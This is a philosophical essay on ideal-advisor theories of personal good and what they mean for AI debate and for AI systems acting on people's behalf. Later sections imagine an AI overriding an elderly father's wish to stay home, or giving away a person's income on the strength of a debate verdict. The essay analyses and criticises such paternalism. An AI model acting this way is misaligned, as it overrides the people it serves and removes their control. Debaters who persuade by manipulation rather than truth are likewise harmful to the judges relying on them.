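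The claim that the changes are beneficial also needs a standard of benefit. If Ana+ becomes more empathetic by learning what other lives are like, that may be morally admirable, but whether it is good for Ana is the sort of question the advisor was meant to answer. Beaulieu could say that the changes are beneficial by Ana's present standards, since she wants to understand her options. This seems right for modest changes. Velleman pointed out, though, that since nobody can actually know everything, there may be many different ways to alter a person so that she could. They might leave her with different desires, and Ana's wish to understand doesn't favour one alteration over another. (Whether the actual Ana would have any reason to listen to the result is a separate objection of Rosati's.)

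Campbell accepts the forgetting and tries to show that the lives can still be compared afterwards. His idealized person experiences each life much as we experience a dream, taking it for reality while it lasts and remembering it vividly on waking. She then compares the lives in pairs. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, none for each it loses, and one for each in which she can't tell the difference. Suppose X feels better than Z, but she can't tell the difference between Y and either of them. X then scores 2 + 1 = 3, Y scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Z scores 0 + 1 = 1, which ranks all three lives even though two of the three comparisons were ties.

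The scores work because Campbell assumes that every life already has some level of satisfaction, which the comparisons only reveal. Suppose instead that Ana+ prefers the order to the law, the law to teaching, and teaching to the order, because each comparison brings out something different in her. Every life then scores 2, and the method produces no ranking. Nothing rules out such circles unless there is an underlying scale, in which case they should arise only through mistakes.

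Campbell can make his assumption because he asks only how satisfying a life feels from the inside, which is a narrower question than Railton's. Anyone who had been through the same experiences should then give the same ranking, so it doesn't matter whether we idealize Susan at 5 or at 50. He suggests that even a lab rat pressing levers might be able to do it. He says explicitly that this ranking needn't match what a person would want for herself. A career as a serial killer might turn out to be the most satisfying life open to someone, and he hopes that most people, once idealized, would still not want it.

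Campbell answers Rosati's worry about an advisor without a character by saying that the idealized person does have a perspective, since the lives she has sampled are her own experiences. He also considers an advisor who is obtuse by nature and is still obtuse whenever he wakes from a life, and replies that so many other perspectives would wear the obtuseness down. This may be true, but it means the process would change the advisor's character, which is what worried Rosati. The change does no harm if the advisor only reports how good each life felt, but it matters a great deal if his preferences are supposed to settle what is good for the man he used to be.

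Campbell also concedes that nobody could, at the same moment, fully appreciate both a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it. He thinks this is no worse than being unable to taste chocolate and strawberry at once. But one person can taste both flavors in turn with the same palate, whereas the sadist and the philanthropist judge by different standards.

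In his 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa denied that the advisor needs the experiences. He argued that she could assess a life flawlessly from facts about it, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it, and he doubted that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. Doctors know that kidney stones hurt more than sprained ankles, though most of them have never had a kidney stone. In a well-known thought experiment, a scientist named Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black and white. Many people think she learns something new when she first sees red. Tupa could agree and still question whether she needs that new knowledge to know that people enjoy sunsets.

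Tupa's reply convincingly answers the objection about reports, but not Rosati's. If a friend who knows your tastes says that you would love pineapple, you have a good reason to want some, and tasting it would add little to the case. Railton's account can also use this point, since Lonnie-Plus can allow for Lonnie's distaste for clear fluids without sharing it. But the friend's advice works because you will judge the pineapple by much the same standards when you eat it as you had when you took the advice. Ana+ could know for certain that Ana would rate her life at 9 after ten years in the order and at 8 after ten more in the law, but she couldn't learn from these ratings which standard of rating to adopt.

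In 2009 Sobel called informed-desire views "the most plausible account on the table", but he did not withdraw his earlier argument. In the same footnote he mentions the first kiss and says that he has not answered every serious criticism. A theory with a large unsolved problem can still be the best available if its rivals have worse ones. But his later defence makes the problem more pressing. Replying to the philosopher David Enoch, he justifies idealization on the ground that it promises an accurate forecast of what each option would be like, and he accepts that an idealization which can't promise this loses the justification.

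### What debaters can tell Ana

The judge of an AI debate learns about lives only from reports. Debaters can describe, quote and predict, but if Sobel is right about reports, no amount of this will acquaint Ana with a life she hasn't lived.

Alice and Bob can still tell Ana how the day runs, how many newcomers leave and in which year, and what the order would allow if her father fell ill. They can also draw on what she has already felt. She has spent a week in silence every year, and she may once have worked under a senior partner whose instructions she thought foolish. These experiences resemble parts of religious life, and a good debater could show her which ones matter most and where they mislead. But she can't work out from them how obedience would seem to her once she had come to believe in it.

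The debaters might even agree about that. Suppose both predict, correctly, that after five years Ana would find obedience a relief from her own ambitions and would no longer miss the law. Alice counts this in favour of the order. Bob replies that the woman who asked the question would be gone by then. Because they agree on the facts, neither can expose a false claim by the other, and the question is still open. Ana must choose between their arguments by standards that life in the order would change.

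Splitting the question into thousands of smaller ones, as some debate protocols do, wouldn't solve this problem. Ana would bring the same inexperience to many of the smaller questions, and the stability condition doesn't protect against that kind of shared error.

Testimony from people who have faced the same choice is useful but hard to interpret. Suppose the debaters find thirty lawyers who entered the order at about Ana's age. Twelve stayed, and eleven of them are glad they did. Eighteen left, and fifteen of them are glad they did. So 26 of the 30 approve of what they chose, which suggests that Ana is unlikely to regret either decision. But Alice can argue that those who left need to feel relieved after giving up so much, and Bob can argue that years of religious training produce contentment whether or not the life is a good one. Both may be right. Those who left come closest to Mill's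 competent judges because they have lived both lives, but they lived them in one sequence and remember the order as people who left it.

A trial period of several years as a newcomer would give Ana direct experience of the order and teach her more about it than any debate could, and she could still leave. But the trial would change the person who has to judge it, as Bob's side argued in the original debate. It would also leave out an important part of life after final vows, which is that leaving is no longer simple.

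She could check for the first problem by recording her verdict before she entered, after each year in the order, and again after six months back in her old job. If the verdicts agreed, she wouldn't have to decide which one to believe. If they changed with where she was living, she would have learned that no one standpoint of hers settles the matter. A debate can help her answer the smaller question of whether the order is worth trying. The leaving rates and the rules on visits are the evidence she needs for that.

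Simulated experience would go further than any trial. Suppose an AI system could give Ana ten years in the order overnight, as in Campbell's dream. To do this accurately, the system would have to predict how she would respond to each day, so it could simply tell her the outcome instead. The simulation would add only the feel of the life, which is unimportant on Tupa's view but is what was missing on Sobel's. But Ana would then wake with a nun's memories. If they stayed vivid, they would change her much as the real years would, and if they faded, she would be left with an unusually good report. crazy88 and the co-author also raise the concern that accurately simulating people might create beings to whom we have responsibilities.

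### Moral questions that depend on experience

Many moral questions don't require knowing what very different lives are like. Debaters can use cases and reasoning to examine whether distance weakens a duty to help, or whether Ana can consistently keep both her principle and her savings. The judge of such a debate needs patience and clear thinking, but not experience of any particular life.

Some other questions also depend on experience, but other people's reports are enough to answer them. The argument that Ana should give away most of her income relies on comparing what hunger does to a stranger with what fewer holidays would do to her. She has never gone hungry for a month, but she only has to know that it is far worse than a year without a holiday, and it is hard to imagine anyone who had known both disagreeing. Since people who have and haven't gone hungry agree about how bad it is,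 she can rely on what they tell her.

The hard cases are those in which a person's earlier and later views disagree. Suppose a woman writes at 60 that she would want no life-prolonging treatment if she developed severe dementia. At 75 she has dementia, seems content, and catches pneumonia. When she wrote the instruction, she couldn't know what the condition would be like for her, and now she can't appreciate the dignity and independence she was trying to protect. Debaters can set out the medical facts and argue about whether her earlier wishes bind her doctors, but they can't supply a judge who knows what it is like to be her at both ages. The problem is worse for animals, since nobody can live a sow's life or ask her how bad it is to spend months in a narrow crate.

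How often this matters depends on the moral standard in use. Railton's standard relies on comparisons between being one person and being another. Sobel and Rosati doubt such comparisons, so their objection applies to close calls on his standard but not to lopsided ones, such as hunger against holidays. Firth's ideal observer would have to perceive both a sadist's pleasure and his victim's terror as vividly as if they were her own. Her task is easier in one respect, because she only has to approve or disapprove of an act, not prefer one of the lives for herself. But she is otherwise a normal human being, who couldn't hold all of those experiences in mind together.

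The judge needs to know much less about unfamiliar lives to decide whether Ana may keep paying for her father's care. Most judges have looked after a parent and had money that somebody else needed more, or have experienced something close to this. Ben probably has too, so he can judge what Ana owes her father far better than he can judge whether she would be happy as a nun.

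## Why should the actual person accept the idealized verdict?

Suppose someone could answer all of these doubts, so that Ana+ exists, knows what both lives would be like for Ana, and wants Ana to enter the religious order. Ana hears this, thinks it over for a few weeks, and still wants to stay in the law. She might admire Ana+ but think the order would suit Ana+ rather than her. An ideal-advisor theorist has to explain what Ana is getting wrong, but Rosati thinks that in some cases a person in Ana's position is making no mistake.

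### Caring about what the advisor wants

Rosati starts from internalism about personal good, which limits a person's good to what she is capable of caring about. She then considers how anyone would become fully informed. Norlin retells her example of someone, here called Greta, who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. To fully understand what it means to live like this, Greta's fully informed counterpart, Greta+, has to grasp how much the remarks hurt, which requires empathizing with Greta's friends. Greta has very little empathy, so Greta+ needs a capacity that Greta lacks. Once she has it, she will probably want Greta to keep such remarks to herself. This may not move Greta, and a missing fact wouldn't explain why, since she already knows that her friends wince and doesn't mind.

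Lonnie, the homesick traveller who craved milk, is different from Greta. Lonnie-Plus knows more than Lonnie, but he recommends clear fluids because Lonnie wants to feel better. If somebody told Lonnie that he was dehydrated, he would probably look for water himself. Greta+'s wish depends on a concern that she acquired while becoming informed, and telling Greta more facts wouldn't give her that concern. Ana may be more like Greta. She goes to the monastery for the quiet. To know what singing before dawn means to a believing nun, Ana+ may need a capacity for reverence that Ana has never had, and that reverence may be why Ana+ recommends the order.

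Rosati doesn't claim that a thing has to attract someone now in order to be good for her. Pineapple would then be no good for anyone who hadn't tried it. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains Rosati's more careful version, which Rosati calls two-tier internalism. Let C* stand for the best possible conditions for judging one's own good. Something is good for Ana only if:

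- in C*, thinking about Ana's situation as someone about to take it over, she would want Ana to have it or choose it; and
- in ordinary optimal conditions, Ana cares about what she would want in C*.

In ordinary optimal conditions, Ana is awake, sober and clear-headed, as most people are most of the time. The second condition, which we can call the caring requirement, is fairly easy to meet. She can dislike the idea of the order, as long as she cares somewhat that she would want it in C*. A man who hates exercise can meet the requirement if it bothers him that he would want to exercise if he understood what his seventies would be like.

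Greta doesn't meet it, and Ana might not either. According to Shemmer, Rosati imagines a person protesting that the fully informed self is "not really her", but is unsure how much force the protest has. Rosati doesn't require the two selves to be the same person in the ordinary sense. She thinks we can accept the informed self's authority if the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for a better viewpoint.

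This is a sensible test, and the result depends on what Ana wanted to know. If she suspected that a week's retreat had given her too rosy a picture of obedience, a report on her tenth year in the order tells her what she wanted to know. But she can fairly ignore any contempt for professional ambition that Ana+ has also acquired, because she never asked for that. Rosati adds that we can't be sure the process won't give the informed self repugnant traits.

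Norlin calls it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them, and it is an empirical question how many would. But the caring requirement is supposed to hold for everything that is good for anyone, so even one person like Greta, who is sober and clear-headed but doesn't care, is a problem. Her advisor has a definite wish for her, but by Rosati's standard it doesn't identify something good for her.

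### An advisor who pities you

Greta+ is kinder than Greta, but Sobel worried in his 1994 paper about an idealized self who is too harsh. Used to near perfection, she might judge her actual self so limited as to be better off dead. Few people would accept that judgment as a discovery about what is good for them.

The usual reply is that the advisor's job is to advise the actual person, not to compare that person's actual and idealized conditions. Even critics give the advisor model some credit for this. Fumagalli quotes Sobel, who wrote that the model "neatly eschews the implausible identification of interests" between the informed and ordinary selves and later called it "a step in the right direction".

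Railton's wording also helps, because if Ana+ considers what to want as someone about to find herself in Ana's place, she has a selfish reason to want Ana's life to go well. Whether she will still pity Ana seems to depend on what she expects to remember. If she expects to remember everything she is losing, she will dread the change and may prefer not to live at all. If she expects to forget it, she will expect to miss nothing and to enjoy Ana's ordinary pleasures. The second reading is better because Ana's actual condition includes not knowing what Ana+ knows. However, Ana+ may be unable to imagine forgetting without dread, and Railton conceded that an advisor may be unable to set her improved condition aside.

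A comment on the LessWrong essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes a different solution, for an AI system that works out what a person would want. The system would give the idealized version of the person an accurate model of the original, so that it could predict her reactions instead of assuming she would react as it does. The idealized version would then not regard her present state as "a huge loss", and it would recognise that she would experience many improvements as large and joyful.

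This removes the pity by letting Ana's predicted reactions settle the matter, rather than Ana+'s own feelings about Ana's life. Ana would then have the same reason to listen to Ana+ as to any good forecaster, which makes the verdict's authority much easier to understand. But this creates a problem for the theory, because a forecast identifies what is good for Ana, while the theory was meant to explain how the advisor's wish makes it good.

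Another reply to Rosati is that a competent advisor wouldn't recommend something that the actual person couldn't respond to. Tubert develops a version of this point against Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who hold that a person can have a reason for action that she is incapable of recognizing or responding to. Their own squash player example counts against them. The fully rational player wants the real one to leave the court because she takes into account what the real one can't do. Tubert argues that an advisor who always does this will never give advice that the person can't respond to.

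So Greta+, knowing that Greta's friends' feelings don't move her, might point out instead that Greta hates eating alone and that people have stopped inviting her to dinner. Greta can respond to that. In many real cases this would answer Rosati well enough, because the advisor can find something the person already cares about that supports the same advice. But it shows only that Greta can act on the advice. If Greta+ wants the change for the sake of the friends, and mentions the dinners because they will persuade Greta, she is managing Greta rather than telling her about her own good.

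### Must a good engage the person at all?

Railton shares part of Rosati's starting point. In a passage that Hawkins quotes, he calls an account of a person's good "intolerably alienated" if it allows that the good might leave that person wholly unmoved. But he requires only that the good would engage the person "if he were rational or aware". Greta+ is aware, and kindness engages her, so Railton's requirement allows that kindness is good for Greta. Rosati's requirement applies to Greta as she ordinarily is, and it rules kindness out.

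Railton's standard handles ignorance better, because a person's good can engage him once he knows about it. But if becoming aware can include gaining new capacities for feeling, almost anything might engage some version of him with those capacities, and the standard excludes very little. Rosati's standard excludes more, but it may make a person's good depend too much on his present limitations.

Beaulieu tries to defend the informed self's authority without changing the standard. Rosati had objected that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Someone's ideals may conflict with her current motives. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals belong among a person's motives. If Ana has long wished that she were less ambitious, that wish is already among the motives Ana+ starts from. When Ana+ recommends the order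 because it would cure her of ambition, she appeals to something Ana cares about, even if Ana's other desires all favour the law.

This works for Ana if she has the ideal, but not for Greta, who has never wished to be more considerate. The information can also change a person's ideals. Ana+ might learn enough about unambitious people to find the ideal naive and drop it. Ana's ideal would then give her a reason to distrust Ana+.

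In *Internalism about a person's good*, Sarch (2010) rejects the principle that Rosati's argument depends on. He contends that none of Rosati's five independent arguments for some form of internalism succeeds. He agrees that two-tier internalism would be the best formulation, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

Hawkins's example of Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil, suggests how such a conflict can arise. If hedonism is true, pleasure is good for her. Yet when she is sober and calm she has no motivation to seek it, and she may well have no respect for the wishes of an informed self who had given up her belief. By Rosati's standard, pleasure would then not be good for Maud, so the standard conflicts with hedonism. Similar examples are easy to imagine for most theories of what is good for people.

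If no theory of well-being meets Rosati's standard, then either the standard is mistaken or all the theories are. Sarch concludes that the standard is mistaken, which seems more reasonable. His argument would remove Rosati's objection, because the order could then be good for Ana even if neither the order nor Ana+'s opinion of it ever moved her.

Ideal-advisor theorists gain less from this than it may seem. One of the main reasons for basing a person's good on her desires, actual or idealized, was the principle that her good has to engage her. Without that principle, a rival theorist can say that friendship and knowledge are good for Ana whatever any version of her would want. That position has its own problems. Hawkins quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's complaint that, on such a view, he could be "extremely well-off" while the goods in his life held no appeal for him and he was "utterly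 miserable".

### Goods a person has and goods she could have

Hawkins keeps some of the connection between a person and her good without accepting Rosati's version of it. She distinguishes the goods a person already has from those the person could have. To illustrate the first kind, she describes Samia, a newspaper writer who sees no value in writing and does it to make a living. It gives her no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained. It is very hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia now. Hawkins concludes that something is good in itself for a person at a particular time only if she responds to it positively then, has a continuing attachment to it, or would respond positively if she were aware of it.

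For goods that a person could have in the future, Hawkins drops the requirement. Martha is an artist whose work benefits from her recurring depressions. A medication would end them and make good relationships possible, but it would change her personality a little and make her art much worse. Suppose life with the medication is the best one open to her. Hawkins thinks that Martha might know every detail of that life and feel no desire for it, especially if she can't identify with the woman she would become. Her lack of desire wouldn't show that the medication was a bad choice, because people can't always care in advance about a good that they would have only after a large change.

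Hawkins also argues that the caring requirement could never hold for everyone, because people disagree about which conditions make a judgment trustworthy. Martha might trust what she would think with full information, and Maud what she would think after a month of prayer. Each would care about the verdict reached under the conditions she prefers. Many people, even when calm and sober, are also content to rely on judgments they know are poorly informed. So even if there were conditions in which everyone would see their own good correctly, some people wouldn't regard those conditions as authoritative.

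On Hawkins's view, Ana's lack of interest in the order today doesn't settle whether joining would be good for her. If she entered, persevered, and never found anything in the life to value, then it wasn't good for her, whatever Ana+ had wanted. This is a fair test of the advisor, and Hawkins doubts that ideal advisors would always pass it. But the evidence comes only after Ana has acted, and even then a positive response is ambiguous, because a sufficiently thorough change in Ana could produce it by itself. Hawkins offers her condition as necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it doesn't show that a recommendation was right.

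Hawkins also warns against confusing a person's response to the facts about her good with her response to the belief that something is good. Perhaps anyone who sincerely judges an option to be best for her will feel some motivation to choose it, but she would feel this whether or not the judgment was true. If Ana came to believe that Ana+ could not be mistaken, she would probably start to feel drawn to the order, but this would be evidence about her faith in Ana+ rather than about the order.

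### Weaker idealizations

Another way to restore the verdict's authority is to make the idealized person more like the actual one. Fumagalli defends the preferences of an ordinary well-informed person but gives up those of a fully informed one, and treats Loeb's and Rosati's doubts about authority as objections only to the latter.

This is mostly right. Ana could become the informed Ana by next month, with the same temperament and the same friends, so it would be odd for her to call that person a stranger. Fumagalli also allows the amount of information required to vary with the person and the choice, which is reasonable, since nobody needs to know as much to pick a film as to take vows. But this leaves open how much information is enough. If Ana would favour the law after ten hours with the facts and the order after twenty, the theory needs a reason to prefer one of these Anas. The reason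 can't be that the better-informed one is always more authoritative, because that leads back towards Ana+.

Shemmer reaches a weaker theory by a different route, which he says doesn't depend on internalism. He looks for the best reading of Railton's formula, that something is good for a person if her fully informed self would want her to want it. Suppose a man is about to drink what he thinks is gin but is actually bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. His informed self wants him to want not to drink it. But he wanted to drink it a moment ago, so his informed self seems to be wishing a sudden, inexplicable change of desire on him, which would be unreasonable to want for anybody. The informed self could instead imagine that the man already knows everything, but then the man would be just like his informed self, and the advice would suit that self rather than the actual man.

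Shemmer's solution is that the informed self can want him to have a desire only if it would be rational for him to adopt it on learning of the wish. He imagines receiving a message from his purported informed self. Before acting on it, he would need good reason to believe several things:

- that the sender is really himself at another time;
- that the sender is fully informed and reasons correctly from ends to means;
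- that the sender really has the desire that the message reports; and
- that the sender has a justification for it which he, or someone he could reasonably trust, could in principle understand.

A warning that the glass contains petrol can meet all of these conditions. The actual person could have the liquid tested, and he already wants to stay alive. A recommendation to switch from chocolate ice cream to vanilla, which he has never tried, meets fewer of them. The informed self tasted both and came to prefer vanilla, but Shemmer regards this change as something that merely happened to him. Nothing the actual person wants makes it a reason for him to switch. The informed self could tell him that vanilla gives the same delight as something he once enjoyed, but nobody could verify that two private experiences match. The informed self's preferences will also keep changing as he has more experiences,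 so they provide no fixed answer. The stable basis for advice is the actual person's own goals and publicly available information about how to achieve them.

Shemmer admits that this reading of the theory conflicts with common sense. In one example, he wants to see an action film, goes to the latest Bond film, and has a terrible time, though it is a good action film. We would say that a drama would have been better for him, but nothing he could have learned beforehand would have justified changing his desire. In another, a bigot's informed self spends two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, comes to respect gay people, and wants the bigot to change. The bigot would conclude that the island had driven his informed self mad. If the bigot has no good reason to accept the advice, then on this reading we can't say that his life would go better if he took it. Shemmer concludes that we must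 give up either the theory or some of our intuitions about well-being.

Shemmer may concede too much. Suppose that nineteen out of twenty people who shared the viewer's tastes and mood wished halfway through the Bond film that they had chosen a drama. That is public information, and the viewer presumably wants to enjoy his evening. Shemmer says that a theory based on desires can't appeal to a general desire for pleasure without circularity, because it was supposed to explain what pleasure is. But most people want to enjoy their evenings, and a theory can count that desire like any other without using it to define their good. If so, good statistics about similar people can justify a lot of advice, including some of what the debaters tell Ana about lawyers who entered the order.

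Murphy (1999) gives up the idealized person in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. On the simple theory, satisfying a person's actual desires is what makes her life go well. Murphy finds no principled basis for counting only the desires she would have if she knew more. He argues that the theory can deal with desires based on false beliefs, and that a desire doesn't contribute less to someone's well-being merely because a false belief caused it.

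Rosati's objection does not apply to this view, because there is no advisor whose authority Ana could question. The view also changes the purpose of a debate about her good. Alice and Bob could still tell Ana whether the order would give her the calm she wants, but they would have no further verdict to reach. The pineapple sceptic remains a difficulty, because the view gives no clear reason to encourage him to try pineapple.

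### The judge and the person who hears only the answer

The people a debate's verdict concerns relate to it in very different ways. Ana, the judge, has followed the arguments. Others may learn only the result, and an AI system may act on the result on behalf of someone who never asked for it.

Rosati's objection applies least to Ana. Each step had to persuade her, given her temperament and concerns at the time, so the conclusion rests mostly on things she already cares about. If she now favours the order, she doesn't have to wonder why someone else's opinion should matter to her. The objection returns if we replace her with the exhaustive judge, who has heard far more than Ana could absorb and may have changed a lot in the process.

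Even for Ana, being persuaded is only limited evidence that the verdict is right. If sincerely believing that something is best for her motivates her to pursue it, she will feel drawn to the order after a bad argument as well as after a good one. She may also have accepted an argument for the same reason that Greta might accept the one about dinner invitations. A debater wins by finding whatever moves the judge, which need not be what makes the conclusion true. Ana has some protection, since Bob can tell her if Alice's argument works only because it flatters her. She can also wait a month after hearing Alice's argument. If she no longer feels drawn to the order by then, her ordinary judgment hasn't endorsed the verdict.

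Suppose that a schoolteacher, Lucia, asks the same question of an AI system that learned from thousands of debates. The system answers, without a debate, that she would be better off in the order. Her position is close to that of the man with the message. She has to believe that the system is reliable, that it has understood her in particular, and that the argument behind its answer depends on her concerns and not on those of the paid raters who judged the debates. This is easy to believe if the answer is that she should see a doctor about a mole. She wants to be healthy, the raters would want that for her too, and she can trust the answer as she would trust a pharmacist. If the answer is that she should take vows, the caring requirement may fail even if she is rational, because the system has given her no reason to care.

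Debate could help Lucia more than an ordinary chatbot could, because it can produce a justification that other people can inspect. Even if she doesn't understand the justification herself, Shemmer's condition is met if someone she reasonably trusts could see why she should accept it. A friend who read the strongest cases for and against the order might be able to tell her which parts applied to her. This would work only if the system supplied the arguments along with the answer and the friend knew Lucia. A stranger such as Ben could confirm that the arguments were good but couldn't tell whether they applied to her.

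### The person an AI acts for

Suppose an AI system manages the care of Ana's father, who lives alone. It books his carers, pays his bills and can arrange a move. The system concludes from a debate that a fully informed version of him would want to live in a nursing home near Ana, where he would have company and fewer falls. He says he wants to stay where he is.

If the system steers the actual person toward an idealized verdict he does not accept, it acts paternalistically. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) takes paternalism to mean limiting someone's liberty or interfering with his decisions for his own good, either against his current values or with indifference to them. He argues that it matters by whose standard the person's judgment is mistaken. When a physician gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it, on the ground that society considers the patient's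 religious beliefs mistaken, the standard comes from outside the patient, and Ben-Moshe calls this external paternalism.

He contrasts this with the case of Mr. R., a married father of three left paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator by a riding accident. A few days later, Mr. R. tells his wife that he wants to be disconnected and allowed to die. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told her that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks that trauma has distorted Mr. R.'s identity and that the doctors should refuse. Ben-Moshe calls this appeal to Mr. R.'s own values internal paternalism. He thinks it is easier to justify, since the doctors would be protecting what Mr. R. really values instead of imposing values on him.

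A person's "real" values can be those of his true self or his ideal self. His true self consists of the fairly stable values most deeply his own, and the evidence for it usually lies in his past, as with the conversation two years ago. His ideal self is who he would be with more imagination or more coherent values, and the evidence for it is a forecast. If Mr. R. also says that he wants more than anything to see his son marry next year, we may hope that a more coherent Mr. R. would keep the ventilator.

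Ben-Moshe considers an objection like Rosati's, asking why anyone should resent the values of his ideal self less than a stranger's if he shares neither. He answers that the true or ideal self has the authority to approve of interference with a person if that person could come to recognize this authority by deliberating from his present judgments. A blow to the head or a non-rational conversion might also make him recognize it, but neither would respect his ability to reason. This test suits Ben-Moshe's version of the ideal self, which differs only modestly from the current one. Greta+ would fail it, because Greta can't deliberate her way to an emotional capacity she lacks, and Railton's A+ might often fail it too.

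Suppose Ana's father would choose the nursing home if he learned he could bring his dog. Then he could reach the verdict by deliberating, so it passes the test. But the system could just tell him about the dog. Ben-Moshe recognizes that interference has a role only when the person could reach the conclusion by deliberating but can't at present, perhaps because he is as preoccupied as Mr. R. The clearest cases are urgent ones, such as stopping the father from drinking petrol. Very few decisions about where to live are so urgent that nobody has time to talk to him.

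Suppose instead that the informed father would want the nursing home because he has learned to enjoy communal meals, which the actual father has hated for eighty years. No deliberation starting from the actual father's present desires would lead him to want the nursing home. Rosati's objection then applies in full, and it matters more than it did for Ana or Lucia, because they could ignore a verdict they didn't accept, while the father would have to live with it.

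A claim about someone's true self is also risky because it can turn his refusal into evidence against him. The intern treats Mr. R.'s request as a symptom of trauma, but would have had no reason to discount a request to stay alive. Yet Mr. R. now knows something about paralysis that he didn't know when he spoke two years ago, before he was paralysed. A debate judge would be guessing about whether the earlier or the present Mr. R. is the true one. An intern's guess affects one patient, and doctors can overrule it, but a system that learned to make such guesses from debates might apply them to everyone who used it.

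An AI system that acts for people can still correct many of their mistakes without claiming to know who they really are. Tubert's distinction between desires that rest on other desires and those that don't is a useful way to limit these corrections. If the father asks for a taxi to the wrong hospital, the system can send it to the right one, because he wants the taxi in order to keep his appointment. His wish to stay in his own home may not rest on any other desire. The system can tell him about the falls and the dog and show him the best argument for moving, but if he still wants to stay, there is no mistake left to correct.

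The question about Ana's income is different because a moral verdict, such as that she ought to give most of her money away, can be correct even if she doesn't care about it. But a system that gave the money away for her would be enforcing a duty, not acting for her own good, so an appeal to her true self couldn't justify it. People accept such enforcement from tax authorities, which act under laws that voters can change and courts can review, but winning a debate doesn't give an AI system that kind of authority.

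## What justifies idealizing, and does that tell us which debate rules to use?

In the case of Ana's father, we assumed that an improved version of him was worth consulting. According to ideal-advisor theories, what a person wants determines what is good for her, but the wants that count are those she would have if she were better informed, not the ones she has now. Critics ask what justifies this substitution. The answer matters for AI debate, which also replaces a judge's first opinion with a later one. If we had a good reason for improving Ana, we might be able to use it to decide which improvements to make.

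### A watch that can't be wrong

The philosopher David Enoch posed the problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005) with an example that Sobel quotes. Anyone who uses a watch to tell the time has a reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a watch in good order is more likely to be right. But if the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a watch that had stopped at ten past four would still be right. Charging the battery might change the time, but it couldn't make the watch more accurate.

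If a person's desires constitute her good, they seem to be like the second watch. Ana can't be wrong about the name she gives her cat. She might pick a different name after reading a book of names, but the first one wasn't a mistake. Likewise, if Ana's desire to stay in the law makes staying good for her, it is hard to see what more information could correct. The theorist could say that Ana+, her idealized self, is better at detecting what is good for Ana. But then Ana+'s wish only tracks what is good for Ana, and something else makes it good.

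Railton can accept this more easily than most, because he thinks facts such as Lonnie's dehydration make clear fluids good for him. Lonnie-Plus's desires are a reliable indicator of what is good for Lonnie. The challenge is harder for theories on which the idealized desire itself makes something good.

Enoch considers four ways to justify idealizing. The natural one is that informed people judge better, but that kind of reason justifies charging only the first watch, not the second. Another is that idealized desires give the right answers about the doomed marriage and the pineapple. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but thinks a theory needs more in its favour. One could list everything that is good for Ana and declare that these things are good for her because they are on the list. Even if the list were right about every case, it would not explain why those things are good for her.

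Lewis suggested a third justification, that we already treat idealized desires as authoritative. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our reaction more once we have. Enoch agrees that people do this, but thinks they do it because they believe, perhaps falsely, that imagining something fully helps them detect a value it has regardless of their reaction. If so, the practice supports idealizing as a way to detect value, as with the first watch.

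The fourth option is to admit that our ordinary idea of value is confused and offer a replacement that keeps its useful parts. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't touch this revisionary kind of theory. The concession is large, because Sobel counts Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton among those who offered their accounts in this spirit. But it only permits them to idealize, without settling how. If Ana asks whether the order would be good for her, and the theorist replaces her question with one about what she would want given certain information, she can ask why the theorist chose that information and not twice as much.

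One might also idealize to leave room for error. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects to the crude relativist view that something is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. On that view nobody's moral attitudes could be mistaken, so reflection would be pointless and moral progress impossible. This is a good reason to want a gap between what Ana thinks and what is true, but any change to Ana would create one. If her good were whatever she would want after a blow to the head, she could be badly mistaken about it now. So the need for a gap gives us no reason to idealize her by adding information rather than by concussing her.

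### Wanting the option as it is

Sobel's 2009 reply first questions the suspicion that philosophers idealize to get answers they had already decided on. A common complaint about ideal-advisor theories is that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. If so, idealizing would be a poor way to get a particular answer.

His main argument returns to the careful ice cream tasting, where the taster cleanses her palate and tries the flavours in a varied sequence. The designer's reason for each rule is that it gives the taster a more accurate impression of what eating each flavour would be like. The designer has this reason even if the tasting is double-blind, so that neither of them knows which flavour is which. The taster could be wrong about what eating a flavour would be like, but the preference she has after tasting them all properly doesn't have to match anything.

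Unlike the watch example, this separates Ana's picture of life in the order from her attitude to it. The picture can be inaccurate, so improving it makes sense for the same reason as charging the first watch. Her attitude is a response to what the picture shows, and on Sobel's view it can still constitute her good. Enoch was right that improvement needs an independent fact to aim at, but for Sobel that fact can simply be what the order is like, which doesn't include whether it is good for her.

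We still need a reason to give authority to the attitude that goes with the accurate picture. Sobel argues that if wanting something makes it good for you, we have to distinguish wanting it from only seeming to want it. He says that a desire that accurate information would destroy is for the option "as it is falsely imagined to be". People recognise this when they get something and say they never really wanted it. Sobel accepts that they did want it in the ordinary sense, but claims that desires that respond to what their objects are really like are better as desires, whatever those objects are. It would look arbitrary to prefer desires that fit their objects less well.

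Sobel also mentions a Humean reason for idealizing. Desires can't be true or false, but someone who forms them with complete and accurate information has had as much help from reason as possible, so we can call her more rational. He sets this reason aside because defenders of idealization don't seem to have had it in mind. Williams requires only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine accurately. Neither requires her to know everything, which would be the obvious requirement if the aim were to be as rational as possible.

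Enoch also argued that theories based on desire should start from actual desires, because their purpose is to connect a person's good with the person she is. Sobel replies that this connection doesn't require her to want the thing already. A visitor who asks a local with similar tastes where to eat doesn't worry that the answer will give him alien desires. People are also sometimes estranged from desires they have. Lewis's addict, for example, hates wanting the drug. A theory that gave authority to every actual desire would give it to the addict's craving, even though that craving is alien to him.

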